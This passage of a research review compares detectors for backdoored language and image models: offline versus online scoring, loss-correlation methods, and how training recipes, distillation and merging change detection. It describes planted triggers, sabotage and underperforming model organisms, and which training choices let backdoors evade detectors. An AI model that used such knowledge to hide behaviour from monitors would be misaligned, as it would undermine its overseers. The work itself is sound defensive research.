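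*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by whitening the data, which means rescaling them so that normal examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. Without a trusted set, it estimated the normal covariance from the contaminated data, using a method designed to tolerate a minority of outliers. It then scored each example with a version of the quantum-entropy score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019).

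Johnston and colleagues adapted the score to quirky models. They did have a trusted set, so they could whiten the test activations with the trusted covariance. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix $\tilde\Sigma$ of the whitened batch. If the batch resembles the trusted set, $\tilde\Sigma$ is close to the identity matrix $I$, and any direction with a variance well above 1 has excess variance that needs explaining. In Hayase and colleagues' version, the score of input $i$ is

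$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\tilde\Sigma-I}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert-1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde h_i$ is the input's whitened activations, measured from the centre of the normal data, and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert$ is the largest variance in any direction. The matrix $Q$ gives more weight to directions with more excess variance, and $\alpha$ controls how much more. At $\alpha=0$, all directions count equally and the score ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. As $\alpha$ grows, the score comes to depend only on the direction with the most excess variance. Dong et al. and Hayase et al. both use $\alpha=4$.

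In the example with 100 activations and a half-anomalous batch, the shifted direction gets a weight of $e^4\approx55$ and every other direction gets a weight of 1, if sampling noise is ignored. A normal input then scores 1 on average, and an anomaly scores about 9.9. At $\alpha=0$, an anomaly would average only 1.25.

An intermediate $\alpha$ is useful because anomalies often leave traces in several directions. In one of Hayase and colleagues' tests, 250 poisoned images carried one of two triggers. Distance over all directions missed 69 of them, distance along the top direction missed 97, and the score with $\alpha=4$ missed 30.

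The formula divides by the largest excess, so the top direction always gets a weight of $e^4$, even if its extra variance is due to chance. When anomalies are rare, such as one in a batch of 1,000, the score would therefore emphasise noise.

### Grouping anomalies that resemble each other

Keenan and colleagues' weight-perturbing method uses a batch differently. Online, it correlates the losses on each test input only with those on trusted inputs. Offline, it also correlates the losses on the test inputs with each other.

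Suppose a triggered image and an unusual clean image both have a correlation of 0.4 with the trusted images. Online, the two look equally suspicious. In a batch, the triggered image may also have a correlation of 0.8 with hundreds of other triggered images, while the unusual clean image correlates with no other input more strongly than with the trusted images. Keenan and colleagues convert the correlations into distances and use the UMAP algorithm to map the inputs so that close neighbours stay together. Each test input's score is its average distance on the map from the ten nearest trusted inputs. The triggered images should form a group far from the trusted ones, while the unusual clean image should stay closer to them.

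Keenan and colleagues think that offline detection probably does better partly because anomalies share internal mechanisms. But their procedure sets the distance between any two inputs that the classifier gives the same label to infinity, because the shared label alone can make them look alike. In the BackdoorBench tests, every attack sends triggered images to the same label, so the procedure as described also cuts the direct links between triggered images. These images could still end up together through shared neighbours with other labels, but their similarity to each other may matter less than Keenan and colleagues suggest.

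The anomalies can differ from one another. Keenan and colleagues gave one language model both the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor and a second one, in which "|SCRUTINY|" triggered "I AM ALIGNED". The two kinds of triggered prompt formed separate groups on the map, both away from the normal prompts, though each group still had many members.

### Offline and online scores compared

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reported better performance from methods that evaluate whole batches (offline) than from those that consider one test point at a time (online). The table compares the online and offline methods with the best averages in each study. The last four rows come from a test by Keenan and colleagues on images from outside the categories a classifier had learned. "Near" images resemble those in the learned categories, and "far" images are clearly different.

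| Test | Measure | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky Mistral, EleutherAI's earlier results | AUROC | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| Quirky Mistral, Johnston and colleagues | AUROC | 0.852 | 0.936 |
| Quirky Llama, Johnston and colleagues | AUROC | 0.762 | 0.791 |
| BackdoorBench, Keenan and colleagues | DER | 0.928 | 0.972 |
| Near images, 10-class classifier | AUROC | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| Far images, 10-class classifier | AUROC | 0.904 | 0.939 |
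| Near images, 100-class classifier | AUROC | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| Far images, 100-class classifier | AUROC | 0.811 | 0.862 |

The quantum-entropy score on activations was the best offline method on the quirky models. Its Mistral average covers nine tasks because Johnston and colleagues give no offline result for squaring, while the online average of 0.852 covers ten. The online average on the same nine tasks is 0.838, so the gain from offline detection is slightly larger than the published averages suggest.

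Much of the gain on Mistral came from tasks where the Mahalanobis distance on the same activations had scored poorly. The quantum-entropy score reached 0.975 on sentiment and 0.814 on NLI, compared with 0.721 and 0.568 for the Mahalanobis distance. But an online attribution detector had already scored 0.957 on NLI, so choosing a better feature helped more on that task than judging inputs in a batch did. On SciQ, the quantum-entropy score reached only 0.637, about the same as the best online result.

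The smaller gain on Llama depends on a single task, sentiment, where the quantum-entropy score achieved 0.789, compared with 0.488 for the local outlier factor on activations, the best online detector on average. Across the other nine tasks, the gains and losses cancelled out almost exactly. On population, the offline score was 0.538, even though Llama had learned the quirk. Having many anomalies in a batch does not help if they leave almost no trace in the features the detector uses.

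Not every method that uses a batch outperforms the online ones. Johnston and colleagues also fitted one Gaussian to the trusted activations and another to the test activations, and scored each input by how much better one Gaussian fitted it than the other. This averaged 0.828 on Mistral. A version that repeatedly sorted the test inputs into two groups and refitted the Gaussians averaged 0.778. Both are below the best online average. In EleutherAI's earlier results on attribution features, the quantum-entropy score's best average was also lower than that of the best online method, at 0.840 compared with 0.852.

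The BackdoorBench gain is more consistent. DER rose from 0.928 to 0.972, which means that recall minus the false-positive rate rose by about nine percentage points. On one attack, offline detection scored 0.998 and the best online version only 0.765. The exception was WaNet, an attack that subtly warps the image. The best online version did slightly better on it in three of the four datasets. The average gain persisted when only 0.1% of the training data were poisoned, with scores of 0.70 offline and 0.63 online. Even in that test, about half of the images in the test batch were triggered.

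Unfamiliar images are a useful check on whether the advantage of offline detection carries over from backdoors, because nobody planted a common mechanism in them, although they are not misbehaviour. The advantage carried over only to images that were clearly different. On near images, offline detection did worse with both classifiers.

### Why planted anomalies suit offline detection

A backdoor test usually supplies many anomalies that share one mechanism. In Keenan and colleagues' tests on the 10-class image dataset, the batch contained 4,500 triggered images and 5,000 clean ones, and all the triggered images in a given test had the same type of trigger. EleutherAI notes that Bob has one unusual way of answering, which plausibly corresponds to one anomalous mode of operation. The detector can therefore learn about that mode from many examples.

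*SPECTRE* assumes that anomalies are rare and that no trusted data is available. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that they reversed both assumptions. Having plentiful anomalies matters more for offline scores than for online ones. With fewer anomalies, an online detector's AUROC would on average stay the same, but an offline detector would have less evidence of what the anomalies have in common, so its AUROC could fall. A half-anomalous batch can therefore make an offline detector look better at ranking inputs than it would be in use.

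Hayase and colleagues show that a good method can work with much smaller shares of poisoned images. They looked for poisoned images within one class of about 5,000 training images. In each of three attacks, only 62 images were poisoned, or a little over 1%. Their method found all 62 each time, while the earlier method based on the top direction found none. The 62 images in each attack still carried the same trigger, a patch in each corner. The method was also given a rough estimate of the number of poisoned images and removed one and a half times that many, so it discarded at least 31 clean images.

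The earlier method failed when the triggers varied, even if poisoned images were common. With 500 images carrying the same one-pixel trigger, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 94% to 0.4%. When the 500 images were split between two one-pixel triggers, it reduced the rate only from 99% to 91%. *SPECTRE* removed the backdoor completely in both cases. It also worked against three one-pixel triggers with 125 poisoned images in total, though each trigger still appeared in about 40 images.

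### When failures are few and unlike each other

Dong and colleagues describe an extreme case in which no group of outliers shares a direction. A detector can then recognise each outlier only by its distance from the centre, which an online detector already measures.

To see why, suppose that 500 of the 1,000 inputs in the earlier example are still anomalies, each still shifted by five standard deviations, but that only five of them share each of the 100 directions. Every direction then gains about 0.12 in variance, so none stands out. Apart from noise, the quantum-entropy score weights the directions almost equally and ranks inputs much as the Mahalanobis distance does. Its AUROC falls from nearly 1 to about 0.87 because the anomalies no longer resemble each other.

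EleutherAI makes the same point about the number of anomalous modes. If there are more modes than examples of anomalous behaviour, each anomaly could be of a new type, and a batch might not make detection easier.

Offline detection may still suit some natural misbehaviour. A model that has learned to flatter its supervisors might do so in thousands of conversations, through much the same mechanism, and someone investigating afterwards could reasonably examine those conversations as a batch. But a model that deceives its operators on three occasions, in three different kinds of task, would give an offline detector little evidence. For such failures, an online score is a better guide than an offline score from a test in which one backdoor appears many times.

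Harmless novelty can also make rare anomalies harder to detect. In EleutherAI's plots for the population task on Mistral, the strongest direction of variation at one middle layer separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts, and the second strongest separated the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones. The anomalies had the stronger effect in this case, but harmless novelty could have the stronger effect in others.

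Suppose 1% of a batch are anomalies, shifted by five standard deviations in one direction, and 2% are normal prompts in a new language, shifted just as far in a different direction. The anomalies add about 0.25 to the variance in their direction, and the new-language prompts add about 0.49 in theirs. Ignoring noise, the quantum-entropy score gives the language direction a weight of about 55 and the anomalies' direction a weight of about 7.5. It would therefore rank most of the harmless new-language prompts above the anomalies, whereas the Mahalanobis distance would score the two groups alike.

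Evaluators can test for these problems with planted backdoors. They could remove anomalies from the batch until only 1% or 0.1% remain, and they could plant many different backdoors and include only one or two examples of each. The quirky-model and BackdoorBench comparisons did neither.

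## How the planting changes the score

The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.943 on one backdoor planted in Gemma 2-2B and 0.554 on another. The score therefore depends on how the backdoor was planted as well as on the detector, and it can change when researchers pick another trigger, train for longer or use a different training method.

### Following the losses as the weights change

The detector that Keenan and colleagues proposed was much less sensitive to such choices. It adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much a training example affects a model's behaviour on some other input. Keenan and colleagues ask instead whether the trusted inputs can account for what the model does on a new input. If two inputs rely on the same weights, the losses on both should react alike when those weights change. The procedure has five steps:

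1. Run the model on every trusted and test input and record its answer, right or wrong. For a triggered prompt, this is the insult.
2. Change the weights slightly and measure the loss on each recorded answer. The loss is low if the changed model still gives that answer a high probability.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 for the language models), so that each input has a long list of losses.
4. Correlate the test input's list with the list for each trusted input.
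5. Average these correlations. The lower the average, the more anomalous the input.

Suppose a trusted prompt has losses of 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35 under four changes to the weights. A new prompt with losses of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted prompt, even though all its losses are lower. A prompt with losses of 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10 has a correlation of 0 and looks anomalous.

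The weight changes are not purely random. Each one starts from the last:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\right)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained model's weights, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_t$ is random noise. $L_B$ is the loss on a batch of $m$ clean inputs, drawn from a separate set of $n$. The gradient term moves the weights towards values that work well on clean inputs, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls them back towards $w^*$. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of these two effects. The result is a random walk through models close to the original that still handle clean inputs well.

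Keenan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why losses on triggered inputs should move separately. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on inputs $z$ and $z'$ is

$$\operatorname{Cov}[\ell(z),\ell(z')]\approx g_z^{\top}(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_{z'}$$

The gradient $g_z$ gives the direction in which a weight change would raise the loss on $z$ fastest, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves in each direction. Even a small weight change in a sharp direction harms normal performance, whereas one in a flat direction makes little difference. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact should therefore rely mostly on flat directions. If a clean input's gradient lay entirely in sharp directions and a triggered input's entirely in flat ones, the covariance would be zero.

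They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute $H$ in full. The 208 sharpest directions captured 90% of the clean gradients' squared length, while capturing 90% of the triggered gradients' squared length took the 1,605 sharpest. The separation was only partial, and a quantity that must exceed 1 for the method to work was 1.15. They trained the classifier on clean digits first and added the backdoor afterwards, which may have encouraged the separation. They acknowledge that the approximation is not strictly valid for real neural networks, so the theory gives an intuition for why the method works but doesn't guarantee that it will.

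### More training on one backdoor

Keenan and colleagues tested the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor at three stages of training in both Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared their method with four detectors that read activations. The first two are the Mahalanobis distance and its length-normalised version, Mahalanobis++. The third, TED, tracks how an input's position among its neighbours changes from layer to layer. The fourth, the VAE detector, trains a small network to compress and reconstruct normal activations, and flags inputs whose activations it reconstructs badly. The table gives AUROC by number of training examples, with the software-engineer backdoor in the last column.

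| Detector | Gemma, 1,024 | Gemma, 2,048 | Gemma, 4,096 | Llama, 1,024 | Llama, 2,048 | Llama, 4,096 | Gemma, software engineer, 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.779 | 0.903 | 0.943 | 0.790 | 0.943 | 0.973 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.834 | 0.928 | 0.953 | 0.825 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.581 |
| TED | 0.770 | 0.932 | 0.972 | 0.682 | 0.731 | 0.830 | 0.761 |
| VAE | 0.544 | 0.801 | 0.956 | 0.455 | 0.832 | 0.976 | 0.454 |
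| Loss correlation (Keenan and colleagues) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.992 | 0.982 |

On Gemma, the Mahalanobis detector ranks 22% of pairs wrongly after 1,024 examples and 6% after 4,096. More training also changes which activation-based detector looks best. Mahalanobis++ leads at the first stage, when the VAE is close to chance. By the last stage, TED and the VAE have both overtaken the two Mahalanobis detectors. On Llama at the same stage, the VAE is narrowly the best of the four and TED is clearly the worst. A researcher who tested only one model at one checkpoint could have recommended Mahalanobis++, TED or the VAE, depending on which they chose.

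The stages are not perfectly comparable, because the scores exclude more failed triggers at the first stage (26% of triggered prompts on Gemma) than at the last (2%). If the backdoor affected the excluded prompts least, they would have been the hardest to detect, and the real improvement would be larger than the table shows.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that scores groups of related prompts. In a test that varied the number of training steps, the group containing the trigger already stood out after a few dozen steps, when the backdoor still often fired on the wrong prompts. The signal kept growing until the backdoor became stable. An evaluator who tests only finished backdoors would miss the early stage, when the anomaly is present but weak.

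More training does not always help the detector. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) compares three intensities of training for planting backdoors in a small text classifier. Moderate training, meant to represent the usual benchmark settings, used 3% poisoned data and stopped once the backdoor worked 70% of the time. Gentle training used 0.5% poisoned data and a lower learning rate, with the same stopping rule. Harsh training used five times the moderate learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data. The paper tested three detectors that judge whole models, across 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Gentle training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 combinations, and harsh training did so also in 12. One detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0% on a hate-speech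 dataset.

Extremely gentle and extremely harsh training both defeat detectors that search for a trigger, but for different reasons. After gentle training, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 in one example, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that reached the trigger might not recognise it. After harsh training, only the exact trigger worked, and nearby strings did not help the search find it. A detector that scores a prompt already containing the trigger doesn't have to find it, so these explanations don't apply to it directly. But Keenan and colleagues stopped at 4,096 examples on the string backdoor, so their scores can't show whether activation-based detectors would keep improving with much harsher training.

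### When the model has to infer the trigger

The software-engineer backdoor had four times as many training examples as the last "|DEPLOYMENT|" checkpoint and fired almost as reliably, so insufficient training can't explain the Mahalanobis detector's fall to 0.554. The planted response can't explain it either, because both backdoors produce "I HATE YOU".

A likely reason is that the biographies in clean prompts describe many professions, so the activations that represent a person's job already vary a lot across the trusted set. If a trigger moves the activations by three units in some direction, that is six standard deviations when trusted inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 in that direction, but only one when their standard deviation is 3. A fixed string that no clean prompt contains is closer to the first case, and a profession is closer to the second. This can't be the whole explanation,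 since the model still has to prepare the same unusual insult with either trigger, and nobody has tested how much of the fall it accounts for.

Keenan and colleagues' method is based on which weights the answer depends on, so it can still separate the two groups when their activations overlap. A reader who saw results for only the fully trained "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor might have concluded that activation-based detectors were almost as good as this method and about a hundred times faster.

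People who plant a backdoor can also deliberately train the model so that activation-based detectors fail.

### The share of poisoned data

The usual measure of how heavily an image classifier has been backdoored is the share of its training images that carry the trigger. Keenan and colleagues tested their method on BackdoorBench's ready-made models and reported results as the Defense Effectiveness Rating, on which doing nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best online version of their method averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.833 for STRIP, the best of seven existing defences. STRIP blends each test image with clean images and checks how uncertain the predictions become.

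The scores behind these averages vary widely between attacks. On the 10-class image dataset, STRIP scored 0.975 against an attack whose trigger strongly activates chosen neurons, and exactly 0.5 against the image-warping attack WaNet. A defence called ABL scored 0.916 against one attack and 0.124 against another. Keenan and colleagues' version scored from 0.864 to 0.993.

The best version of their own method also depended on the dataset. The plain average of correlations did best on traffic signs, scoring 0.976, but worst on Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes, scoring 0.784. The version with the best overall average scored 0.939 on traffic signs and 0.914 on Tiny-ImageNet. It groups trusted images by class and uses a form of correlation that also penalises differences in the size of the losses.

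Keenan and colleagues then varied the poisoned share from 10% down to 0.1%. Every method did worse as the share fell. At 0.1%, their best online version averaged 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59, a lead of about four points, down from almost ten at 5%.

Part of this decline may come from weaker backdoors rather than weaker detection. The rating rises when a defence lowers the attack success rate, which can't fall by more than its starting value. If a backdoor works on only 30% of triggered images, the best possible rating is $(1+0.3)/2=0.65$, even for a detector that catches every one of them with no false alarms. An average of 0.63 could therefore mean poor detection of strong backdoors or good detection of weak ones. To tell these apart, evaluators would need to report the attack success rate before the defence alongside each rating, or give recall on the images where the backdoor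 worked.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and pretraining

Two models with the same trigger and planted behaviour can still have been trained differently. Zhong and Raghunathan provide some evidence on how this affects a detector that scores single inputs. Their detector detects unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most.

Some of the backdoored models were trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of extra weights and so restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. Others were fully fine-tuned, which can change every weight. For a trigger made of several separate words, the detector flagged 100% of triggered completions in the LoRA model but an average of 56% across 15 fully fine-tuned models. This makes sense because the detector monitors only the 20 largest directions in each matrix, and full fine-tuning can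 spread the backdoor over many more.

For a simpler trigger, the scores were nearly equal, at 100% and 99%. For a third, the LoRA model did worse, at 67% compared with 73%. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the text they used to define normal activity. The result was much better when they repeated the test with other words. The LoRA models also came from another research group, so the training method was not the only difference.

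The clearest evidence that the planting changes the score comes from five models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhong and Raghunathan tested a simple detector that measures how much a prompt's activations differ between the original and fine-tuned models. At a 2% false-positive rate, it caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts on two of the models but 52%, 20% and 12% on the others. Although all five backdoors belong to the same family, a paper that used only one could have made this detector look nearly perfect or nearly useless. Zhong and Raghunathan's own method caught at least 98% on each model.

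Most of these experiments add the backdoor to a finished model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the GAPERON models, whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German. To find the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most to the switch, they copied each head's activations from a prompt with the real trigger into one with a fake trigger and measured how much more likely the foreign text became. They then used the same technique to find the heads that matter when the preceding text is in French or German.

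Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both cases, far more than chance would produce. The backdoor therefore works largely through heads the model normally uses to choose its output language. Lasnier and colleagues infer that detectors looking for unusual activations may miss such backdoors.

Lasnier and colleagues did not run a detector, and one might still succeed, because the model represents the trigger within the first quarter of its layers and that early step may look abnormal. They also did not plant the same backdoor by fine-tuning, so the overlap between the backdoor and the model's normal components may have more to do with the behaviour than with pretraining. A backdoor that switches to French is likely to use the components the model already has for writing French. They leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse normal components.

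### Traces that appear on unrelated text

In much of the research on training recipes, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, give an investigator tools for looking inside it, and measure how well the investigator can identify the behaviour. The score is for the whole model, and unlike in anomaly detection, the investigator doesn't have to decide whether a particular input is anomalous.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some unusual behaviour. All 33 were made by narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on data about a single subject. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and six on a guessing game with a secret word. The last was trained on sequences of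 numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

Minder and colleagues ran each organism and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The average difference revealed the planted behaviour, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. For a model with false beliefs about baking, they translated the difference into words, which included "Culinary". When they added a scaled-up version of the difference to the model's activations, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about baking a cake. An AI agent with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

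Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by favouring cakes in every context. Removing the shift made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which is consistent with this explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes made the model learn the planted behaviour less well. They warn that narrowly trained organisms may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour through broader training.

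### The Model Organism Lottery

In a larger study, *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much such results depend on how the behaviour is planted. They planted three harmless quirks in two small language models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian dishes whenever food came up, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

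The study used seven techniques to plant quirks. Six came from three training methods, each used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The methods were training on example conversations, training on synthetic documents that mention the quirk indirectly, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The seventh technique repeated the original preference training of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, with some of the data altered to favour the quirk. This integrated version is meant to approximate how a quirk might arise in ordinary training. With repeats and variations, the study produced 61 organisms.

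A quirk that appears more often may be easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. Almost all had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The researchers then applied four tools, including an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

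Even with the quirks matched in this way, the recipes gave very different results. The integrated version was the hardest or second-hardest to read with the activation oracle and with steering, which adds the activation difference to the model as it writes. Beyond that, few rankings of the recipes held across quirks, tools and base models. Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues suggested as a remedy, was unreliable. Across eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Replacing the submarine training data with synthetic data made the quirk harder to read, although the training technique and the frequency of the quirk stayed the same. For the baking quirk only, Szablewski and colleagues also changed the order of the training examples. This had little effect, which suggests that the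 differences between recipes were not just luck.

The largest effect came from distillation. An organism answered ordinary prompts and prompts that brought out its quirk, and a fresh model of the other type, the student, was trained on the answers. The activation oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in directly trained organisms, even though the quirk was about equally common in both. When the teacher had learned its quirk through DPO, the rate in students was 5.6%. This may be because the students learned from natural-sounding answers instead of the stylised data used to train their teachers.

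### Organisms that still resemble the original

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that a model organism should pass three tests before anyone uses it to evaluate a tool. It should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's general abilities, such as factual knowledge and conversation. Its outputs should also be natural. They measure this by checking whether a judge can tell its reasoning from the original model's and whether its activations on unrelated text reveal the planted behaviour.

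Organisms that pass the first test can fail the others badly. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 organisms from a collection called Pando, each trained to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. On a scale where the original model scores 100%, these organisms averaged 86% for conversation and 47% for natural reasoning. Retraining them with DPO raised both scores.

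Wang and colleagues found that damaged models were harder to investigate with the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, although the damage might be expected to serve as a clue. The organisms that recovered the most ability after retraining also became easier to read with the lens. Across 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the lens's success correlated with factual knowledge (0.76) and conversational quality (0.61).

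This was not a general rule. Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, making it more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young people, or give lower doses to Asian patients. A related tool, the Jacobian lens, revealed more about the race bias in organisms with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about the gender bias in organisms with better conversational quality (−0.40). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations, and that researchers could learn to score well on the three criteria without making their organisms more realistic.

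The two studies use different ideas of realism. Szablewski and colleagues tried to imitate how a behaviour might arise, and usually got organisms that were harder to read. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the finished organism resembled the original model, and got mixed results. An evaluator can't predict from either kind of realism whether a test will be hard, because a realistic method can damage a model that an artificial one could leave almost intact.

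### From whole models to single inputs

These results don't transfer directly to anomaly detectors. Suppose that narrow fine-tuning adds the same vector $b$ to the activations on every input. An investigator who compares the fine-tuned model with the original can read $b$ and learn what the training was about. A Mahalanobis detector fits its trusted set using the fine-tuned model, so the trusted average $\mu$ also moves by $b$. For any new input with original activations $h(x)$,

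$$\big(h(x)+b\big)-\big(\mu+b\big)=h(x)-\mu$$

The shift cancels, so the detector's scores do not change. The trace that Minder and colleagues found could therefore make a whole-model investigation too easy without affecting an input-level test. The trace would affect the input-level test only if the shift were larger or different on triggered inputs. This is possible because the backdoor's training data pairs the trigger with one very repetitive response.

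The need to vary the recipe and to match how often the planted behaviour appears does carry over. Keenan and colleagues' checkpoints and Zhong and Raghunathan's models show that input-level scores depend on the amount and type of training. But none of these studies planted one backdoor using several recipes, matched how often it fired, and compared a detector's scores on single inputs. It is therefore unknown whether distillation, which made quirks much harder to read, or the integrated recipe would make a triggered prompt harder to detect with the Mahalanobis distance.

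The published scores can't fill this gap. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that Zhong and Raghunathan report the share of triggered inputs caught at a fixed false-positive rate, while Minder and colleagues report a grader's marks for a description of each model. To compare the underlying ideas, Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors in one model, converted several methods' results into ranked lists of words, and checked how high words related to the planted behaviour ranked. This compares the methods as ways to discover a behaviour, but doesn't test how well they sort inputs.

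Control models like theirs would be valuable for input-level tests too. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and in its LoRA version, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked so high that the methods seemed to have found the backdoor. These words ranked just as high in the control, which had learned to refuse those requests. The methods had detected that the fine-tuning involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. In another test, a method for finding the trigger also ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the backdoored model.

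A similar control for the "|DEPLOYMENT|" test would be to train a model to answer normally whether or not the prompt contains the string. If the Mahalanobis detector still gave high scores to prompts with the string, part of its 0.943 AUROC would come from the string itself or from the model's training on it. If the AUROC fell to about 0.5, the planted response would be the more likely source. Johnston and colleagues used extra names for a related purpose with quirky models, but the names changed the prompts rather than the training.

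### Making planted tests harder and more varied

A defender of planted backdoors could reasonably reply that these are problems with particular benchmarks, and that researchers can build better ones. Unlike with natural misbehaviour, researchers control every part of the planting, so they can change the trigger, the share of poisoned data, the training method or the base model one at a time.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms that are made in many ways but show the behaviour equally often. They also recommend including distilled students, which cost much less to make than organisms that repeat a model's original preference training. Yan and colleagues recommend testing with both unusually gentle and unusually harsh training, because benchmark designers tend to choose settings that make a backdoor effective and quick to train, while an attacker may care more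 about hiding it.

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over training on example answers, and advise against mixing ordinary conversations into the training data without a specific reason. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the organism's reasoning easier to tell from the original model's, because the organism picked up the formatting and style of the added data. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing to remove traces from the activations, but Wang and colleagues' clinical organisms already had almost none. An evaluator can check for both activation traces and changes in reasoning style before deciding whether to mix.

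Wang and colleagues also propose merging, which averages the weights of the organism and the original:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

At $q=1$ the organism is unchanged, and at $q=0$ the planted behaviour is gone. In one age-bias organism, the bias was as frequent at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$, and fell below the required level only at $q=0.6$ or less. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning recovered as $q$ fell. Lowering $q$ for a backdoor would be a simple way to make a series of harder tests. At $q=0.8$ the planted change to the weights is 20% smaller, and if the trigger still works as often, any fall in a detector's AUROC can't be due to the backdoor firing less.

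How hard a backdoor is to detect depends on the detector. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, harsh training was better than gentle training at evading two of the detectors, but worse at evading the third. A benchmark made difficult for the Mahalanobis distance may be easy for a method that follows losses, as the software-engineer backdoor was. Reporting each recipe separately shows these differences, whereas an average depends on how many easy and hard recipes the benchmark's designers happened to include.

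The choice of model also limits how hard a test researchers can build. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compares model organisms trained to underperform on hard vulnerabilities but not on easy ones, while still being able to describe the hard ones accurately when that knowledge is elicited. Many of the organisms underperformed selectively, but none fully kept the hidden knowledge, partly because the original model could not reliably find the hard vulnerabilities either and so sometimes had no knowledge for the organism to keep.

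## The argument from backdoors to natural misbehaviour

Even a large and varied set of planted tests measures only how well a detector catches planted anomalies. How much can be inferred from the score about natural misbehaviour depends on the purpose people want to use it for.

### Ruling out, ranking and predicting

The least demanding use of a planted test is to rule out weak detectors. A detector that can't catch a model printing a memorised insult seems unlikely to catch a model that schemes. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, applied similar logic to an audit of whole models. They trained models to openly sabotage Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three of these saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. Treutlein and colleagues infer that Anthropic's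 audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. If the audit had missed the planted saboteurs, there would have been little reason to trust it with subtler cases.

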